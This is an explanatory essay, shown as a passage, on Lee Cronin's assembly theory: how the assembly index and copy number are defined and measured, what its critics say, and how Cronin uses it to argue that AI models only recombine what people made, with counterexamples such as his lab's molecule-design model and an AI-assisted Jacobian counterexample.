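# Lee Cronin's use of assembly theory to argue about intelligence and AI

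## What does assembly theory measure?

Lee Cronin holds the Regius Chair of Chemistry at the University of Glasgow. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Leroy (Lee) Cronin* page, he also founded and runs the company Chemify and works on "chemputing", which turns computer code into chemical reactions and molecules. He began work on assembly theory in 2014 and has developed it with the physicist Sara Walker of Arizona State University and other colleagues. The theory describes an object by the fewest steps that could build it and the number of copies that exist.

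Cronin uses assembly theory to argue that today's AI models only rework what people have made, because intelligence and real novelty need a long history of selection. In a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Lee Cronin*), he called the AI doom scenario "nonsensical in the extreme" and said he had seen no evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive soon. In his argument, "history" and "selection" have technical meanings that come from the theory's chemistry.

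### Counting the joins

The best-known statement of assembly theory is a 2023 *Nature* paper by Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*. It defines an object as something finite and distinguishable that lasts over time and can be broken into smaller pieces. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused.

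*Understanding Assembly Indices*, a web guide by Mathis, Patarroyo and Cronin, uses the word ABRACADABRA as an example of how the count works. Joining A and B makes AB, adding R makes ABR, and adding A makes ABRA, which is three joins. Adding C, A and D one at a time gives ABRACAD after six. The ABRA already built can then be reused to finish the word in one more join, so the index is 7. Adding every letter singly would take 10 joins, and reusing only AB would take 9. A second use of a block of k letters saves k − 1 joins, so reusing ABRA saves three.

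So the index depends on both length and repetition. Eight A's in a row take only three joins (AA, then AAAA, then all eight). The string AABRACADRBA has the same letters as ABRACADABRA but a higher index. It needs all 10 joins because no pair of letters in it occurs twice.

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and each join overlaps an atom of one piece with an atom of another. The calculation respects valence, the number of bonds that each kind of atom can form, and usually leaves out hydrogen to keep the computation manageable. It ignores temperature, reagents and everything else that determines whether a reaction would work, so the index describes a best case rather than a practical way to make the molecule. Molecules with the same formula can have different indices. *The Physics of Causation* (Cronin and Walker, 2026) compares two arrangements of 11 carbon and 24 hydrogen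 atoms, one with an index of 5 and the other, which has more internal repetition, with an index of 4.

Cronin and Walker's main example is Taxol, a cancer drug found in the bark of the Pacific yew. Its molecule has 47 carbon atoms, 51 hydrogens, 14 oxygens and one nitrogen, and they give it an index of 23. Older work put its path length at 30. Such figures can fall as algorithms improve, because the shortest path is hard to find and some programs guarantee only an upper limit. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (2025), which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

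### Why copies matter

The assembly index alone is not enough, because a random jumble like the scrambled string also scores high. Cronin told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had long sensed that copies were important but couldn't explain why. He then realized that extreme randomness and extreme complexity look the same in a single specimen, and that copies make it possible to distinguish them.

There are about 49 million ways to write eleven letters with an alphabet of five. One sheet of paper with AABRACADRBA on it could easily be the result of random typing, but a thousand sheets with that same string could not, and anyone who found them would conclude that something had copied it. Assembly theory applies this reasoning to an object's copy number, the count of its identical copies. Each further joining step multiplies the number of things that could have formed instead, so the chance that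 an undirected process makes the same complex object repeatedly shrinks very fast as the assembly index rises.

Taxol is an example. More than 10²³ different molecules could share its formula, yet a gram of yew bark contains around 10¹⁶ copies of taxol. Something in the tree must make the chemical reactions follow the same path every time, and biologists know that enzymes specified by the tree's genes do this. Cronin compares the process to a car factory, and his slogan for the inference is "complexity in abundance is evidence of selection". He specifies that the mechanism is a physical process, such as a cell or a production line, not a mysterious memory in the universe at large. Cronin and Walker call the accumulated stock of such objects and mechanisms causal memory.

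Both halves of the slogan are necessary. Carbon dioxide molecules are extremely abundant, but they aren't evidence of selection because they take very few steps to build. What counts as a copy also depends on the instrument. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a chemist whose detector can't distinguish them will count them as identical.

Sharma and colleagues combined the two numbers in a single quantity, which they call assembly:

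A = Σ eᵃ × (n − 1) / N

The sum runs over every distinct kind of object in a collection. For each kind, a is the assembly index and n is the copy number. N is the total number of objects, and e is about 2.718. An object with only one copy adds nothing, because n − 1 is zero. Each extra step in the index multiplies an object's weight by e, so one more copy of an object with index 7 adds about as much as 148 more copies of an object with index 2. Sharma and colleagues describe the result as the total amount of selection needed to produce the collection, but that is an interpretation that depends on what selection means.

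### Selection in the broad sense

Cronin and Walker use "selection" to mean any process that narrows a set of options to those that persist. Most biologists apply the word only to organisms with genes and offspring. Cronin and Walker treat Darwinian natural selection as one case, and they need the broader meaning because they want to say that selection operated before genes existed.

In the interview, Cronin gives the example of an acidic pond. A chain of carbon atoms may survive in it, while a chain that mixes carbon with nitrogen and oxygen reacts and rearranges. In that case, the pond has selected the carbon chain. He adds that interesting selection requires something that keeps destroying the objects and something that keeps remaking them, so a rock that sits on a mountainside for four billion years is not much of a case. This is stricter than the written definition, which requires only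 persistence.

The group's use of "selection" has also changed. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues said that they meant a process similar to selection in Darwinian evolution, although they did not model the functions on which it might act. Two years later Kempes and colleagues extended the term to a range of processes, from simple differences in reaction rates, where selection is weakest, to modern genetics, where it is strongest. Cronin conceded in the interview that describing the selection as "non-biological" might have made the *Nature* paper clearer. Jaeger (2024), who is outside the group, argues in *Assembly Theory* that the vagueness confuses evolutionary biologists, who find no populations, individuals or genes in the theory, but also lets the theory apply to very different kinds of system.

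The definition of selection is broad enough to include human design. A chemist who purifies the reagents and controls the conditions is narrowing the options, so a molecule she makes this way can have a high assembly index without contradicting the theory. Sharma and colleagues expect the same approach to extend to human languages and computer programs, provided someone can specify the basic parts and the permitted ways of joining them, but the measurements that support the theory come from molecules.

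### The 2021 experiment

Cronin arrived at the index by thinking about mass spectrometers, instruments that weigh molecules and can also break them into charged fragments. A molecule with few repeated parts produces more varied fragments than one with many, so the instrument records more separate peaks.

In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) compared the calculated assembly index of more than 100 small molecules and short protein chains with the number of peaks in their mass spectra, and found a correlation of 0.89. This is strong enough to estimate an unknown molecule's index without working out its structure, though any single estimate has a fair margin of error.

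They then tested mixtures. The biological samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, Taxol, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. They compared these with laboratory mixtures made without enzymes, such as the products of spark-discharge experiments that imitate the early Earth, and with extracts of quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite. Coal and burnt yeast represented matter that had once been alive. The analysts also received unlabelled samples, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite, sediment from a bay, and biological material about 30,000 and about 14 million years old. For each mixture, the team fragmented the 15 most abundant ions detected, estimated an index for each, and took the highest as the sample's score.

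Only samples derived from life scored above about 15, but not all of them did: the bay sediment and some of the whisky scored lower. A low score therefore cannot show whether a sample came from life, since living things also make many simple molecules. The method depends entirely on the claim that lifeless chemistry never produces a score above about 15.

The paper supports that claim in two ways. The first is the samples themselves, which include a small but useful blind group to guard against analysts finding what they expect. The second is a simulation in which Marshall and colleagues modelled undirected assembly as random walks through three million branching trees. They found that a particular molecule with an index between 15 and 20 would form by chance about once in 10²³ tries, or one molecule in a mole of material. The exact figure depends on how fast the possibilities are assumed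 to multiply, so Kempes and colleagues call the threshold essentially empirical. The Glasgow group still uses a value of about 15 in Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*. Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) dispute that threshold in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, citing mineral-forming ions whose index they put as high as 21.

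### A formula for the threshold

Why should there be a ceiling at all? Cronin and Walker's 2026 paper answers with a deliberately simple model. Imagine a stock of N objects that combine with no preference whatever. At each step an object can turn into any of b new kinds, where b is the branching factor, and the material divides equally: one share stays where it is and b shares move on. After d steps, each kind of object has N / (1 + b)ᵈ⁺¹ copies. The number drops by the same factor every time, and at some depth it falls below M, the smallest number of copies that the instrument can detect. Solving for that depth gives the highest index that anyone should observe without selection:

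a = ⌊ln(N / M) / ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

The half-brackets mean "round down to a whole number". Cronin and Walker take N = 10²⁰ molecules, roughly a millimole, a detection limit of M = 10,000 copies, and b = 12. N / M is then 10¹⁶, whose natural logarithm is 36.84. Dividing that by the natural logarithm of 13, which is 2.565, gives 14.36. This rounds down to 14, and subtracting 1 leaves 13. The result matches the model's predicted copy numbers, which are about 25,000 of each kind of object after 13 steps, well above the detection limit, and only about 2,000 after 14.

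Thirteen is also the highest index that the group reports from lifeless samples in the laboratory, and it found molecules above 15 only among the products of life. This match is not independent confirmation, because Cronin and Walker chose the branching factor, b, to make the formula return the laboratory result of 13. For the same sample, b = 5 would give a ceiling of 19, and b = 20 would give 11.

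The model does show that the ceiling rises slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of material. A full mole of lifeless material, a thousand times as much, should reach 16 with the same detector, which an experiment could check. Even with as many objects as there are atoms in the observable universe, and an instrument that could detect a single copy, the formula gives only 70 (Cronin and Walker say about 71). They expect the true ceilings to be lower, since larger molecules can react in more ways and b should grow along the path.

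The assumption of equal shares is harder to accept. Real chemical reactions strongly favour some products over others, so a molecule favoured by local conditions could pass the ceiling with no organism or chemist involved. Cronin and Walker reply that haphazard differences in reaction rates are too weak to offset the rapid growth in the number of possibilities. They may be right, but the formula can't show this because it assumes that no product is favoured. An object above the ceiling shows that something favoured it, but experiments like the one in 2021 are needed to test whether that something has to be life or technology.

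## Why does Cronin think intelligence and novelty need a long history of selection?

The ceiling on undirected chemistry is where Cronin's argument about minds starts. The rest of the argument is scattered. Its first steps appear in the 2026 paper by Cronin and Walker, and the later ones come mainly from his 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Complex objects do not turn up in many copies by chance. Each depends on a lineage, a chain of earlier objects and processes.
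2. Whatever persists becomes causal memory, the stock of objects and mechanisms from which the next things must come.
3. New things arise when existing objects interact in a future that nothing has fixed yet. Most of them vanish, and a few last long enough to join the memory.
4. On Earth this went on for billions of years and produced cells, then animals with senses, then brains that remember and imagine.
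5. Intelligence, and the ability to produce real novelty, therefore need a long history of selection.

Steps 1 to 4 describe how intelligence arose on one planet. Step 5 is a stronger claim about what intelligence requires anywhere, and a description of the past alone can't establish it.

### Lineage and causal memory

Cronin and Walker begin with spontaneous generation, the old belief that boiled broth left in the open would produce microbes by itself. When experimenters sterilised the broth and kept contamination out, nothing grew, because microbes come from other microbes. Cronin and Walker think something similar holds for every sufficiently complex object, from Taxol to a watch.

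Cronin and Walker use ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, to explain what they mean by memory. Ribosomes have existed on Earth for billions of years because cells keep making new ones. The memory is the cells and their machinery. Cronin and Walker also use ribosomes to distinguish what is possible from what is probable. Because ribosomes exist on Earth, they are possible anywhere in the universe, but they are probable only where something can make them. If life from Earth settled on Mars, ribosomes could become probable there too.

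Cronin extends this argument to the Boltzmann brain, a thought experiment from physics in which random motion, given enough time, assembles a conscious brain. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the idea leaves out the chain of evolution that a brain requires, and he put the probability of such a brain at zero.

The written theory doesn't support that zero. In the simple model behind the ceiling, the expected number of copies becomes extremely small but never reaches zero. Cronin and Walker also hold that assigning a likelihood to an object is meaningless when no mechanism exists to make it. On that view, a Boltzmann brain can't be given any probability, not even zero. It would also be a single copy, and assembly theory gives no basis for conclusions from single copies. These problems do little to weaken step 1, which only needs chance to be too weak to matter.

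### How new things arise

The 2026 paper has a more careful account of novelty than the interview. When existing objects interact with their surroundings, they occasionally produce a new kind of object. Usually the new object falls apart and leaves no trace. Cronin and Walker write that to have any lasting effect, it must survive longer than it typically takes for something else to build on it.

Suppose a new molecule lasts an hour. If reactions around it would use it within minutes, it can become part of larger molecules, and perhaps of a process that makes more of it. If they would take a week, the molecule will be gone before they can use it, and every step that led to it must happen again. Objects that are used in time join the causal memory and make further objects possible. Cronin and Walker compare this effect to a ratchet, although it can reverse when objects die out and the possibilities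 that depended on them are lost.

They conclude that no fixed algorithm could list future objects. An algorithm works on symbols and rules that someone specified beforehand. In this history, each new object can become a part or a tool for making later ones, so the symbols and rules change along the way, and nobody can identify a new kind of object, or give it an assembly index, until it exists. A computer can simulate any finite stretch of this history afterwards, but it can't predict which new objects will appear, persist and matter.

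Given unlimited time, a program could list every arrangement of known atoms and bonds, including Taxol. Cronin and Walker accept that combinations of known units are computable in this sense, but they deny that such a list would show which molecules will come to exist or cover everything that could ever exist.

So the result limits prediction, but it provides no test for which processes are creative. Nobody can list in advance what a chemistry laboratory or a stock exchange will produce either.

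On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised the example of the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. Some of these rules generate patterns that nobody can foresee without running them. Cronin replied that an automaton needs time as well as a rule and a starting state, and that by running it "you're mining that number in time". He also called automata generators of "pseudo-complexity", and pointed out that people, who are products of selection, invent the rules. The example still weakens his case, because it shows that a completely fixed rule can produce results that surprise everyone, so surprise isn't evidence that the future is open.

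### Novelty and the open future

In the same interview Cronin defined novelty as "a genuinely new configuration that is not predicted by the past", which he said people discover in the present. He said he was working some of this out as he spoke, and that he wanted experiments to show that such novelty exists.

If novelty means only that no observer predicted the configuration, then it is common, and the cellular automaton produces plenty of it. Cronin wants it to mean that nothing in the past could have fixed the outcome, which requires a universe whose future is undetermined. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the universe looks deterministic in hindsight but is undetermined going forward, and he offered an argument that he credits partly to the physicist Nicolas Gisin.

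To calculate exactly what will happen when two golf balls collide, a physicist would need their positions to infinitely many decimal places. Cronin argues that a golf ball is finite and has no room to store an infinitely long number, so its starting position can't completely determine the outcome. Fridman asked how he knew that the ball couldn't store it. A simpler objection is that a ball might have an exact position without storing a description of it. Gisin's view of real numbers in physics is a serious minority one, but nothing in the chemistry of assembly tests it, and Cronin and Walker call the open future a conjecture.

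Cronin said that when objects meet, "the more different their histories, the more novelty they generate in time going forward". He thinks the human brain is good at combining things with different histories because its environment keeps supplying it with new material.

The claim sounds plausible, and part of it might be measurable. Cronin described how his team estimates how far apart organisms are on the tree of life by comparing the molecular parts they share, which is at least a rough measure of how different two histories are. Novelty has no matching measure. When Fridman remarked that the novelty of human work is hard to quantify too, Cronin answered with the idea of colliding histories, which explains where novelty might come from but not how to measure it. As stated, the idea also applies to any objects with different histories, living or not.

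### From cells to imagination

Cronin describes four stages on the way to intelligence: the origin of life, multicellular bodies, movement, and senses. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that an animal that can see something coming, remember the past, examine the present and imagine the future "can do something amazing". He adds a late step in which humans became Turing-complete, a computer science term for a system that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

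Fridman asked whether Cronin was saying that selection *is* intelligence. Cronin replied, "Kind of," but added that humans have partly escaped Darwinian trial and error because they can reject a bad idea without trying it. He also argues that imagination has a causal role, because people picture something that doesn't exist and then build it, which changes what happens next.

This is a reasonable, if very compressed, natural history. It supports the claim that selection can produce intelligence, since it did so at least once. It is much harder to learn from one planet whether intelligence needs those stages, or needs them in that order. The yew, for example, makes Taxol with machinery that evolved over an immense time, but chemists can now make it from scratch by another route. Cronin and Walker can answer that the chemists also have a long lineage, and that technology branches off from biology.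 That answer protects the theory, but it also means that an object can inherit its history from its makers. The need for a long lineage then applies to everything people build, and it doesn't limit what those things can do.

### What the index says about the past

"The history is in the objects," Cronin said in the interview, and his argument relies on this idea. However, the assembly index is the number of steps in the shortest possible route to an object, and it does not record the route the object actually took. Cronin and Walker state that the index is "independent of formation history".

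ABRACADABRA has an assembly index of 7 whether someone types it letter by letter, pastes it together from blocks or photocopies it. Cronin and Walker note that an object may take more steps to form than its index, because the process that made it may not have followed the shortest path. They call the intermediate pieces on the shortest path "virtual objects", which may never have existed separately.

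On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman pointed out to Cronin that an object doesn't come with a Wikipedia page about its history. Cronin accepted that "infer" was the right word and that the shortest path is "not the history". To him, the path shows how much work it would take to make the object without an existing machine. That is a sensible use of a minimum, but it doesn't show which process made the object or how that process went.

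### Is it only data compression?

The most persistent dispute about the theory concerns that minimum. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024), including the computer scientist Hector Zenil, argue that the assembly index is an old idea under a new name. LZ compression, named after Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, is the family of methods behind ZIP files. An LZ program finds blocks that have already appeared and replaces each repeat with a short reference. Reusing ABRA to finish ABRACADABRA works in much the same way, and the critics point out that teachers already use ABRACADABRA to explain LZ.

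They claim that the assembly index equals the size of the smallest context-free grammar for an object, the smallest set of replacement rules that generates it. They also claim that the index is fully equivalent to Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable data are. They complain about missing controls, and report that ordinary compression programs separate biological from non-biological molecules as well as the index does, or better, and that earlier work with such methods covered more than 15,000 compounds.

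Abrahão and colleagues say that the assembly index doesn't explain selection, contrary to the title of the 2023 *Nature* paper, and that the paper's argument is circular. In that paper, Sharma and colleagues compared strings that joined at random with strings that joined selectively, and took the difference as evidence of selectivity, though they had built the selectivity in themselves. The comparison can illustrate what selection does to a collection of objects, but it can't show that selection happened in nature.

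The 2025 reply by Kempes and colleagues, including Cronin and Walker, is strongest on the mathematics. For example, the strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc both contain three z's, two b's and one c, so they have the same Shannon entropy when it is calculated from letter frequencies, and the same length under Huffman coding, which gives common letters shorter codes. Yet their assembly indices are 4 and 5 respectively, because only the first string has a block, zb, that is worth reusing.

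The assembly index and LZW, a common member of the LZ family, count steps differently for a run of one repeated letter. Ten LZW steps reach a run of 55 letters, while ten joins reach 1,024, because each join can double what already exists. So the index is not identical to these methods. Kempes and colleagues also cite their NP-completeness proof as evidence of a difference, since the standard compression methods are fast. Proofs of this kind need care. Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, writes that an earlier attempt broke the theory's own principles by allowing only a predefined set of joins. The two worked examples don't depend on any such proof.

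But in their reply, Kempes and colleagues have not ruled out that the index is equivalent to *optimal* compression, the slow kind that finds the shortest possible result, and they say that such an equivalence would not harm the theory. Walker's group has since moved closer to the critics' mathematics by using algorithms for formal grammars to put bounds on the index in *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The critics overstated their case when they claimed that the index is fully equivalent to entropy and LZ, but they were right that it is closely related to compression.

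Kempes and colleagues give an example that shows why the kind of complexity matters. Imagine a polymer (a chain molecule) whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number *e*. A short computer program can calculate those digits, so the chain has low algorithmic complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. But the early Earth had no computers to run the program. The chain would have to form unit by unit, like any random chain of that length, so the assembly index is a better guide to how hard it would be to make.

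This reply is strong for the origin of life but much weaker for minds. People and the machines they build can calculate the digits of *e*. Once such systems exist, a short rule can easily produce something with a high assembly index, so the reason for preferring the index over the shortest program no longer holds.

Cronin had already partly conceded the criticism that the theory does not explain selection. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the *Nature* paper offered a way to quantify selection before biology, and that a mechanism had to come next.

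### Steps are not years

On 25 November 2026, the biologist PZ Myers, who had dismissed assembly theory on his blog three years earlier, reported in Pharyngula's *Sunk without a trace* (2026) that a new critique of Cronin had come out. He was probably referring to Philip Moriarty's *What time is it in Assembly Space?* (2026), which has the same date and cites Myers. Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, argues that the theory's treatment of time breaks a rule first-year physics students learn, that the two sides of an equation must have the same units.

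His target is the derivation of eᵃ, the weight that an object with index a receives in the assembly equation. Cronin and Walker suppose that the number of "virtual copies" behind an object, v, grew over past time t at a rate h:

v = (1 + h)ᵗ

They set h equal to 1/P, where P is the number of possibilities from which each step selects, and they also treat h as a small interval of time. This gives t = aP, and so:

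v = (1 + 1/P)ᵃᴾ

As P grows without limit, the right-hand side approaches eᵃ. Cronin and Walker also use this limit to represent the open future, with its unlimited range of possibilities. The derivation assumes the open future and provides no evidence for it.

Moriarty objects that h can't be a rate, a length of time and a pure number all at once. Cronin and Walker say that t is time "as measured by clocks", so t = aP equates an amount of time with a pure number. The equation would also mean that every object took infinitely long to form once P is infinite. The algebra does work if t counts ticks, and it is then the standard formula for compound interest. But the formula has no connection to clocks until someone specifies how long a tick lasts. Cronin and Walker never specify this, so Moriarty is right on this point.

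He also objects on chemical grounds. Cronin and Walker say that objects above the threshold cannot form in abundance "in finite time" without selection, but any process with a steady rate above zero has a finite average waiting time. The length of that wait matters, and it depends on temperature, energy and reaction rates, which the threshold formula leaves out. A molecule with a high index that forms through easy reactions could form faster than one with a low index that must get over a single large energy barrier.

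This doesn't undermine the laboratory results, because they don't depend on the derivation. Cronin's phrase "a long history" has weaker support, because the index counts joins rather than time. Of two objects with the same index, one could have taken a billion years to form and the other an afternoon. If intelligence needs a history that is long in time, the evidence for that has to come from fossils and genes.

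### From molecules to minds

Cronin and Walker name languages and memes among the things that could have an assembly space, but their data are on molecules. Kempes and colleagues expect future uses of the theory in language and many types of technology. The laboratory methods that Siebert and colleagues name, mass spectrometry, infrared spectroscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance, all work on molecules. None of these papers reports a measured assembly index for a text, an idea or an AI system.

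It is easy to calculate an assembly index for a string of letters such as ABRACADABRA, and researchers have gone on to study other abstract strings. *Templated Assembly Theory* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Łukaszyk and Bieniawski on binary messages. For other objects, the first difficulty is choosing the units. Chemists can agree on bonds, but Cronin told the Lex Fridman Podcast that when his laboratory began working on emojis, it immediately ran into the problem of how many pixels to use and how to break the picture up. When discussing the assembly index of the human brain, he asked, "what does that even mean?" He then suggested listing the anatomical features that all human brains share, doing the same for whales, chimpanzees and birds, and using the number of animals as the copy number. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a feature, and a different list would give a different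 index.

The molecular work also used lifeless samples for calibration. Random strings might serve as a baseline for texts, but it is hard to say what would serve as one for ideas, since every known idea comes from a mind. Without agreed units and a baseline, extending assembly theory from molecules to minds is an analogy.

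## Do AI models only recombine what people have made?

Cronin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that AI models are "mining the past", while the human brain appears to "mine the future". He was talking about large language models, which learn to predict and generate text by training on very large amounts of it. He was impressed by them and expected them to get better, but he objected that everything they produce comes from their training set. In his view, any output that looks new is interpolation, meaning that it lies between or close to the training examples.

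He added that people correct and tweak the models all the time, which he called "cheating". A product like ChatGPT does rely heavily on human correction. Chemistry students rely on it too, and nobody concludes that chemistry graduates can't have ideas. Correction would matter to the argument only if models never got anything new right without it.

Cronin's deeper objection is that language models extend patterns but can't build explanations. He illustrates this with a story from the physicist David Deutsch, in which a farmer feeds a chicken every day and the chicken is happy to see him until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of data but no explanation of why the farmer was feeding it. Cronin defended his claims about the limits of AI again in an October 2024 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira (Doom Debates, *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira*, 2024).

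### The primes below 1,000

Cronin told Fridman that he could show "on the back of a piece of paper" why a language model will never come up with anything truly novel. In his example, a model is trained to pick out the primes between zero and 1,000 by being given all the primes in that range. Cronin said the model still wouldn't know what a prime number is. He said it might start to guess some correctly, but it would never produce anything outside its dataset.

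There are 168 primes below 1,000. A model could memorise them, or it could learn a shortcut, such as the fact that every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. But non-primes can have the same endings. Of 1,001, 1,003, 1,007 and 1,009, only 1,009 is prime (the others are 7 × 143, 17 × 59 and 19 × 53). A model that had learned only the shortcut couldn't tell them apart, so Cronin is describing a real kind of failure.

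Fridman replied that he didn't see why the system couldn't generate an algorithm for primes instead. The simplest one divides a number by every prime up to its square root. For 1,009, those are the eleven primes from 2 to 31, and every division leaves a remainder, so it is prime. The same procedure works for numbers nobody has tested, so a system that writes and runs this program can immediately produce results that aren't in its dataset.

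Cronin answered that this too could be settled on paper, but he moved on to the nature of reasoning without demonstrating it. He could have said that the model must have read about trial division somewhere, which is probably true, as it is of most people who know the method. But he would then be making a claim about where the method came from, rather than claiming that the outputs stay inside the data.

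No finite list determines a rule, because infinitely many rules agree on every number below 1,000 and disagree about 1,009. This applies equally to a model and to a child who has only the list. Knowing about division helps the child, but a model trained on the internet has read about division too. The example works against a model that has seen only a list of numbers, but Cronin was arguing about a different kind of system.

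### The electron-density model

A better test case is a model that Cronin's own laboratory built to design small "guest" molecules that fit inside a hollow "host" molecule. He told Fridman that his team had trained it on molecules with up to nine heavy atoms, meaning atoms other than hydrogen, and that it then generated molecules with 12, "no problem". He accepted that the molecules were new to his team, but on whether they were truly novel, he said, "Not really because they were constrained by the host."

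Parrilla-Gutiérrez, Granda, Cronin and colleagues published the work in 2024 as *Electron density-based GPT for optimization and suggestion of host–guest binders*. The training data were 133,885 small molecules, each represented as a three-dimensional cloud of electron density. One network learned to compress a cloud into a list of numbers and to turn such a list back into a cloud. To design a guest, the program starts with random lists and adjusts them step by step so that the guest's cloud overlaps less with the host's and its positive regions sit near the host's negative ones. A transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, then translates the finished cloud into a chemical formula written as text.

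For a doughnut-shaped host, the program generated nine known guests and seven previously unreported ones. For a larger metal-organic cage, it generated four unreported guests, which bound rather weakly. Laboratory measurements confirmed that all eleven new guests bind. In a separate check, about 80% of molecules generated from random starting points were absent from the training set.

The program received no examples of guests that fit these hosts. It used only the host's structure and general information about small molecules, so its training data didn't show that a particular guest would bind. One of the seven new guests bound moderately well, although earlier chemists had reported that molecules of its type could not enter the host. This result comes close to Cronin's definition of novelty as something the past did not predict.

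A chemist, though, chose which candidates to test, based on their resemblance to known guests, intuition and whether a supplier sold them. A molecule that a supplier already sells isn't new, so the discovery was that it fits the host. Parrilla-Gutiérrez and colleagues also say the model is unlikely to generate molecules with more than ten heavy atoms, which is hard to reconcile with Cronin's relaxed remark about 12.

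Cronin's reason for denying novelty is the weakest part of his account. He argues that the hollow host molecule narrows the options for its guest, but in assembly theory selection also narrows the options. If constraints ruled out novelty, evolution would never have produced anything new. The enzymes in yew trees, for example, constrain how Taxol is made far more tightly than the host constrains its guest.

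### Recombination inside assembly theory

Assembly theory itself creates a larger difficulty for Cronin. He and Walker reason that complex objects can't appear spontaneously, so the only way to make a new one is to "reuse preceding steps in new combinations". Cronin told Fridman that his group had even begun to treat mathematical theorems this way, building them up from a minimal set of axioms, although he said he was well out of his depth there. On this account, every molecule and every proof is a recombination of earlier things, so recombination doesn't distinguish AI models from anything else.

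Cronin's example of a human leap fits the same pattern. He once called his nephew Bill "Billy", which the boy dislikes, and the boy answered by calling him Leroy. Cronin was struck that his nephew could do this without any training. But the boy had noticed his uncle lengthening a name and cleverly reused that step in return.

The claim that AI models only interpolate between their examples is narrower than the claim that they only recombine them, and it would be a serious criticism if true. But joining parts is not interpolation. Taxol doesn't lie "between" carbon and hydrogen in any useful sense, and a system that can keep joining things may produce something far from what it started with. To show that models only interpolate, Cronin would need to show that they stay close to their examples, and assembly theory has no measure of closeness.

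His best reply is that it matters where the parts come from and what happens to the result. He told Fridman that people have to expand their dataset to survive. They also combine things with different histories, and what they make can last and become material for others. A trained model works from a fixed stock of material, and its outputs disappear unless someone keeps them. Scarfe and Budd (2026) defend a related view of creativity in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, writing that "the path matters" and that those who ignore it get "slop".

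This describes a text predictor of 2023 fairly well, but it is less true of a system that learns by trial and reward. Such a system makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful kinds more common, which is selection in Cronin's broad sense. A chess program can learn this way by playing against itself and find moves that no human game contains. People still wrote the rules of chess and decided that winning was the goal, but this affects where the program's goals come from, not whether its moves are new.

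Agents that run experiments are even less limited to recombining what people have made, because their results come from the world. Cronin's laboratory wants to build one. Parrilla-Gutiérrez and colleagues plan to have a robot make the molecules that their model proposes, and to connect design and testing in a closed loop. Such a system could get unexpected results from its surroundings and would make physical products. If AI models lack these two things, Cronin is working on a system that would have them.

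It is odd to deny that a language model draws on differing histories, since its training text includes chemistry, case law and jokes by people who never met. Cronin partly recognized this on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that some people explain creative leaps as the result of training across many domains, and added, "that may be true. And I may be completely wrong."

Sara Walker, his co-author, takes a different view of AI. In her essay *AI Is Life*, she places technology within life's lineage. In their joint paper, she and Cronin express the same idea more generally, naming the origin of life from geochemistry and the origin of technology from biology as the two most significant transitions in Earth's evolution. On this view, a language model is a recent product of the long history that Cronin says intelligence needs, so he can't object that it has no history. But belonging to this lineage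 doesn't make a thing inventive, since the printing press, to which Cronin compared AI in the interview, belongs to it too.

### The audit trail

Cronin said he would change his mind if a person, a chatbot or anything else produced something truly novel that he could not predict, "even having full audit trail from the past".

Cronin deserves credit for setting a test that applies to people as well as machines. But if a full audit trail includes the training data, the finished model, the prompt and the random numbers the program used, anyone who has it could in principle rerun the program and get the same output. No ordinary computer program could then pass the test, however brilliant its output, while a person could hardly fail it, since nobody can make such a record of a brain, let alone rerun it. On this reading, the test shows whether we can copy a system, which has little to do with creativity.

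In a fairer version of the test, an expert who knew everything the model had read and what the user had asked would try to predict the model's output without rerunning it. Mathematics is a good place to try this, because experts know the existing work well and can check an answer conclusively.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that the conjecture had been open since 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return several others by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always land in different places, so the map can be undone locally. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map could then undo the original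 everywhere.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a three-dimensional map that refutes this. He had used the AI model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to:

(u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The first point is easy to check by hand, because when x and y are zero, the only term left is the z in the first coordinate.

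In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. According to figures from Tao in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a typical map of this size would have to satisfy 1,329 equations at once with only 360 adjustable coefficients.

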